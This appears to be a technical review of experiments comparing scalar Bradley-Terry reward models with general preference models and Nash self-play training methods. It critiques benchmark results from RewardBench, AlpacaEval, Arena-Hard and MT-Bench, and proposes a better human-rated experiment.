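Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They compared Bradley-Terry rewards with rewards from ordinary classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs, using six base language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four amounts of annotation and five random seeds. They conclude that classifiers are an effective alternative. Both methods give each response a single score, so the experiment tests the Bradley-Terry loss, not whether a single scale is adequate. All the runs also rely on the same two datasets, so the evidence is less varied than the number of runs suggests.

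In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reward model learns more from ratings or from comparisons. Earlier attempts to answer this had used different prompts and responses for each kind of label. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds on the same responses. Three to five annotators rated two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The score is the share of pairs the model orders correctly, averaged over four categories.

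| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| Reads both responses and names the better one | 90.0% |
| Reads both responses and explains its choice | 88.1% |

The sampling error on these scores is roughly half a percentage point, so regression and weighted Bradley-Terry did about equally well. After a further adjustment, the combined model reached 94.1%, the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024. The two models that read both responses together could in principle represent cycles, yet they did worse than every scalar model. But they had to generate text instead of a score, so this result is only weak evidence for keeping scalar rewards.

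The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of annotators' preference between them, as expected if both reflect a single scale. But the annotators had just rated both responses when they compared them, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. The comparisons still added some detail, since annotators showed an overall preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

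Before training, Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and another 22% where the average preference rounded to zero. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the pairs where a scale shared by all raters is most likely to fail.

### More numbers, higher benchmark scores

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares a Bradley-Terry reward with the general preference model, both trained on about 80,000 comparisons from a public collection by the company Skywork. Huang and colleagues later trained both models and their own hybrid, which adds a cyclic term to a score, on a version of the same collection. They also tested the models on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one good response out of four.

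| Base model | Preference model | RewardBench, original | RewardBench, retrained | RewardBench 2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 74.9% | 79.8% | 55.9% |
| | General, two numbers | 80.3% | 81.0% | 55.3% |
| | General, four numbers | 80.4% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| | Hybrid, two numbers and a score | – | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.6% | 90.5% | 70.1% |
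| | General, two numbers | 91.4% | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| | General, four numbers | 91.6% | 91.1% | 69.7% |
| | Hybrid, two numbers and a score | – | 91.8% | 71.0% |

The largest gain in the original experiment was 7.4 points, from 74.9% to 82.3%, for a Gemma model that gave each response a vector of six numbers. Six was the best of the four vector lengths on that same benchmark. Most of the gain is lost when the comparison is with the retrained Bradley-Terry model, which scored five points higher than the original one.

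One possible reason is a scaling factor. Huang and colleagues multiplied the score gaps by ten before applying the logistic function for all three kinds of model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives the Bradley-Terry loss without this factor, but lists one for the general preference model. Other features of the general model seem less important. Gemma versions without the prompt-dependent weights, the fixed vector length, or both still scored 80% to 82%.

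RewardBench can't measure the benefit of representing cyclic preferences, because each prompt has only one pair of responses with a known correct order, and a scalar reward can match any such order. On most of RewardBench 2, a scalar reward only has to score the one good response highest. Any advantage that more complex models show on these benchmarks must therefore come from something other than representing cycles, such as extra parameters, easier training or chance.

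On RewardBench 2 with Gemma 2B, the hybrid beat the best general preference model by 1.23 points and Bradley-Terry by 1.70. Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties section, where several answers are equally correct and the model should prefer all of them to the wrong ones. On that section, the hybrid scored 39.2% with Gemma and 74.5% with Llama, while Bradley-Terry scored 37.3% and 73.5%. All the Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that the section has 102 prompts. If so, the hybrid led Bradley-Terry by two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama. On math, the Llama hybrid scored 4.4 points below Bradley-Terry.

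### Cycles made by switching criteria

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* had to construct preference cycles to test them directly. It used UltraFeedback, which contains AI ratings of each response for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. It selected sets of three responses where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty, then labeled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances.

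After 50 passes through the training data, the general preference model predicted every test comparison correctly in all four datasets. The Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar reward can score at most 66.7%, because any ranking of three responses gets at least one comparison in a cycle wrong. That limit is the right benchmark, rather than random guessing, which the paper's abstract uses. The Bradley-Terry model came close to the limit in three of the four datasets.

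The experiment confirms that the general preference model can learn cycles in practice as well as in theory. It doesn't show how often raters' choices form cycles, because the labels didn't come from raters. The criterion is a hidden context of the kind Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. A reward model that received the criterion as part of its input could predict all the labels by giving each response one score per criterion.

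*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also gives two examples meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. In one, three responses, A, B and C, describe an arts center in Mississippi. The paper attributes the cycle to hypothetical evaluators, some of whom might prefer A to B, some B to C and others C to A. The listed ratings on four criteria total 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, so anyone who weighted the criteria equally would have had no cycle.

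### Training policies with each preference model

The same paper also trains policies, and its design isolates the effect of the preference model well. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went through three rounds of self-play, with either a Bradley-Terry model or a general preference model supplying the preferences. The researchers trained it with SPPO, which rewards a response for its win rate, and with a variant called GPO, which uses its average log odds of winning. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge comparing each answer with one from a reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

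| Size of preference model, method | Win rate: Bradley-Terry | Win rate: general | Length-controlled: Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled: general | Extra length with general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

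After the third round, in all four settings, policies trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates than their Bradley-Terry counterparts but lower length-controlled win rates. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o mini as the judge, although one of the length-controlled gaps was negligible. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the policy with the longest answers fell from 8.03 before training to 7.54, while its Bradley-Terry counterpart rose to 8.26.

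The researchers suggest that the general preference model may be better at recognizing comprehensive answers. But the results would look the same if it had instead learned to overrate long answers. In a further test, they normalized the training objective by length. After one round, the length-controlled win rates were 45.55% with the general model and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry.

Huang and colleagues used a similar design, with GPT-4o mini as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. The table below shows their results after three rounds. The last row uses a new method, dynamic SPPO, which changes the weights on the hybrid's two parts from round to round.

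| Preference model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (2B) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (8B) | Arena-Hard (2B) | Arena-Hard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, dynamic SPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The full method beat Bradley-Terry by about five points with the 2-billion-parameter preference model but by only about one point with the larger one. On MT-Bench with the larger model, it scored slightly below Bradley-Terry, 7.86 to 7.99.

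Dynamic SPPO relies mostly on the scalar reward. In round t, it multiplies the gap between scores by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. Over three rounds, the score gap is multiplied by 2.0, 1.7 and 1.6, and the cyclic term by 0, 0.3 and 0.4. With the larger preference model, reversing the schedule to start with only the cyclic term lowered the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 38.7%. Constant weights gave 40.6%.

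Larger score gaps also strengthen the training signal, which could explain some of the improvement. A useful control would be to train with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward whose gaps are multiplied by the same amounts.

### Nash-MD against RLHF

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model matched human choices in up to about 78% of high-confidence test comparisons, compared with 76% for the reward model.

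They then trained policies from the same starting model and had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare the summaries, using 2,000 samples for each pair of policies. The margin of error was at most 2.3 points. The table shows how Nash-MD did against the RLHF policy with different amounts of the starting model mixed into its training opponent.

| Weight on the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
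|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Two of the eight settings clearly beat RLHF, and three clearly lost to it. All eight used the same preference model, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. The policy that did worst had a fixed opponent during training, so it was maximizing a scalar reward. RLHF also maximizes a scalar reward, yet it beat this policy 85% of the time, so a scalar reward alone can't explain the poor performance.

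The comparison with RLHF also changed both the preference model and the training objective. The KL penalties differed too, with a constant of 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the Nash methods. These penalties applied to rewards on different scales. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment illustrates how to use their method and isn't meant to show that it is superior.

PaLM 2's majority choices among all 14 policies in the experiment were transitive except among four nearly tied policies, where no majority exceeded 51.2%. This suggests that one scale was enough to rank the finished policies. However, the majorities are averages over many posts, so they could hide cycles among the summaries of a single post.

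### Nash methods trained on scalar scores

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the preference game to several opponents. In the main version, MNPO, the policy plays against a weighted mixture of its earlier versions. They trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds, with new prompts and newly generated responses in each, and used GPT-5 mini as the judge. They compared MNPO with two earlier Nash methods, SPPO and INPO, and with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't need the starting model during training.

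| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

MNPO scored highest on all three benchmarks, beating DPO by 6.6 points on Arena-Hard. But the training preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that combines ratings of several attributes into one score, so those preferences can't form a cycle. MNPO's lead is therefore evidence about how to train on scalar preferences, not about whether a single score can represent human preferences.

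Wu and colleagues suggest that using several past opponents makes training more stable, which could help whether or not preferences are transitive. New data could also help, since standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of responses. Isolating the effect of the game would require running DPO for the same number of rounds with new responses. Tuning could also contribute, since Wu and colleagues found that the best settings varied between rounds.

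They also tried a version in which three players each learn from a different reward model. One player had the highest AlpacaEval score of all, 59.6%. The preferences that the paper calls diverse come from the different reward models, each with its own scalar score. This version is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The gains on other benchmarks are less impressive. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, MNPO solved one of 30 problems (3.3%) and the earlier methods solved none. The paper cites this difference as evidence of superior reasoning.

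AlpacaEval scores seem to depend heavily on style. The untrained Gemma model scored 50.2%, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 29.4%. On Arena-Hard, Llama scored higher, at 59.2% to Gemma's 45.0%.

### The missing comparison with human raters

All the policy results above come from AI judges. Huang and colleagues also had one person judge 500 pairs of AlpacaEval responses, and this person agreed with GPT-4o mini on 442 (88%). Three GPT judges ranked three of their policies in the same order. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks. But related judges can share a bias, and one person's judgments can't show whether a policy serves raters who disagree with one another.

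A better experiment would have people compare policies trained with scalar and general preference models. Both models should learn from the same human comparisons, including many triads in which one rater repeatedly judged all three pairs. Researchers would then train policies with each model, using the same methods, number of new responses and length limits.

New raters would compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which. If the general preference model helps because it can represent cycles, its advantage should be largest on prompts where raters' choices form cycles. If one policy's true win rate were 53%, a manageable 2,200 or so independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
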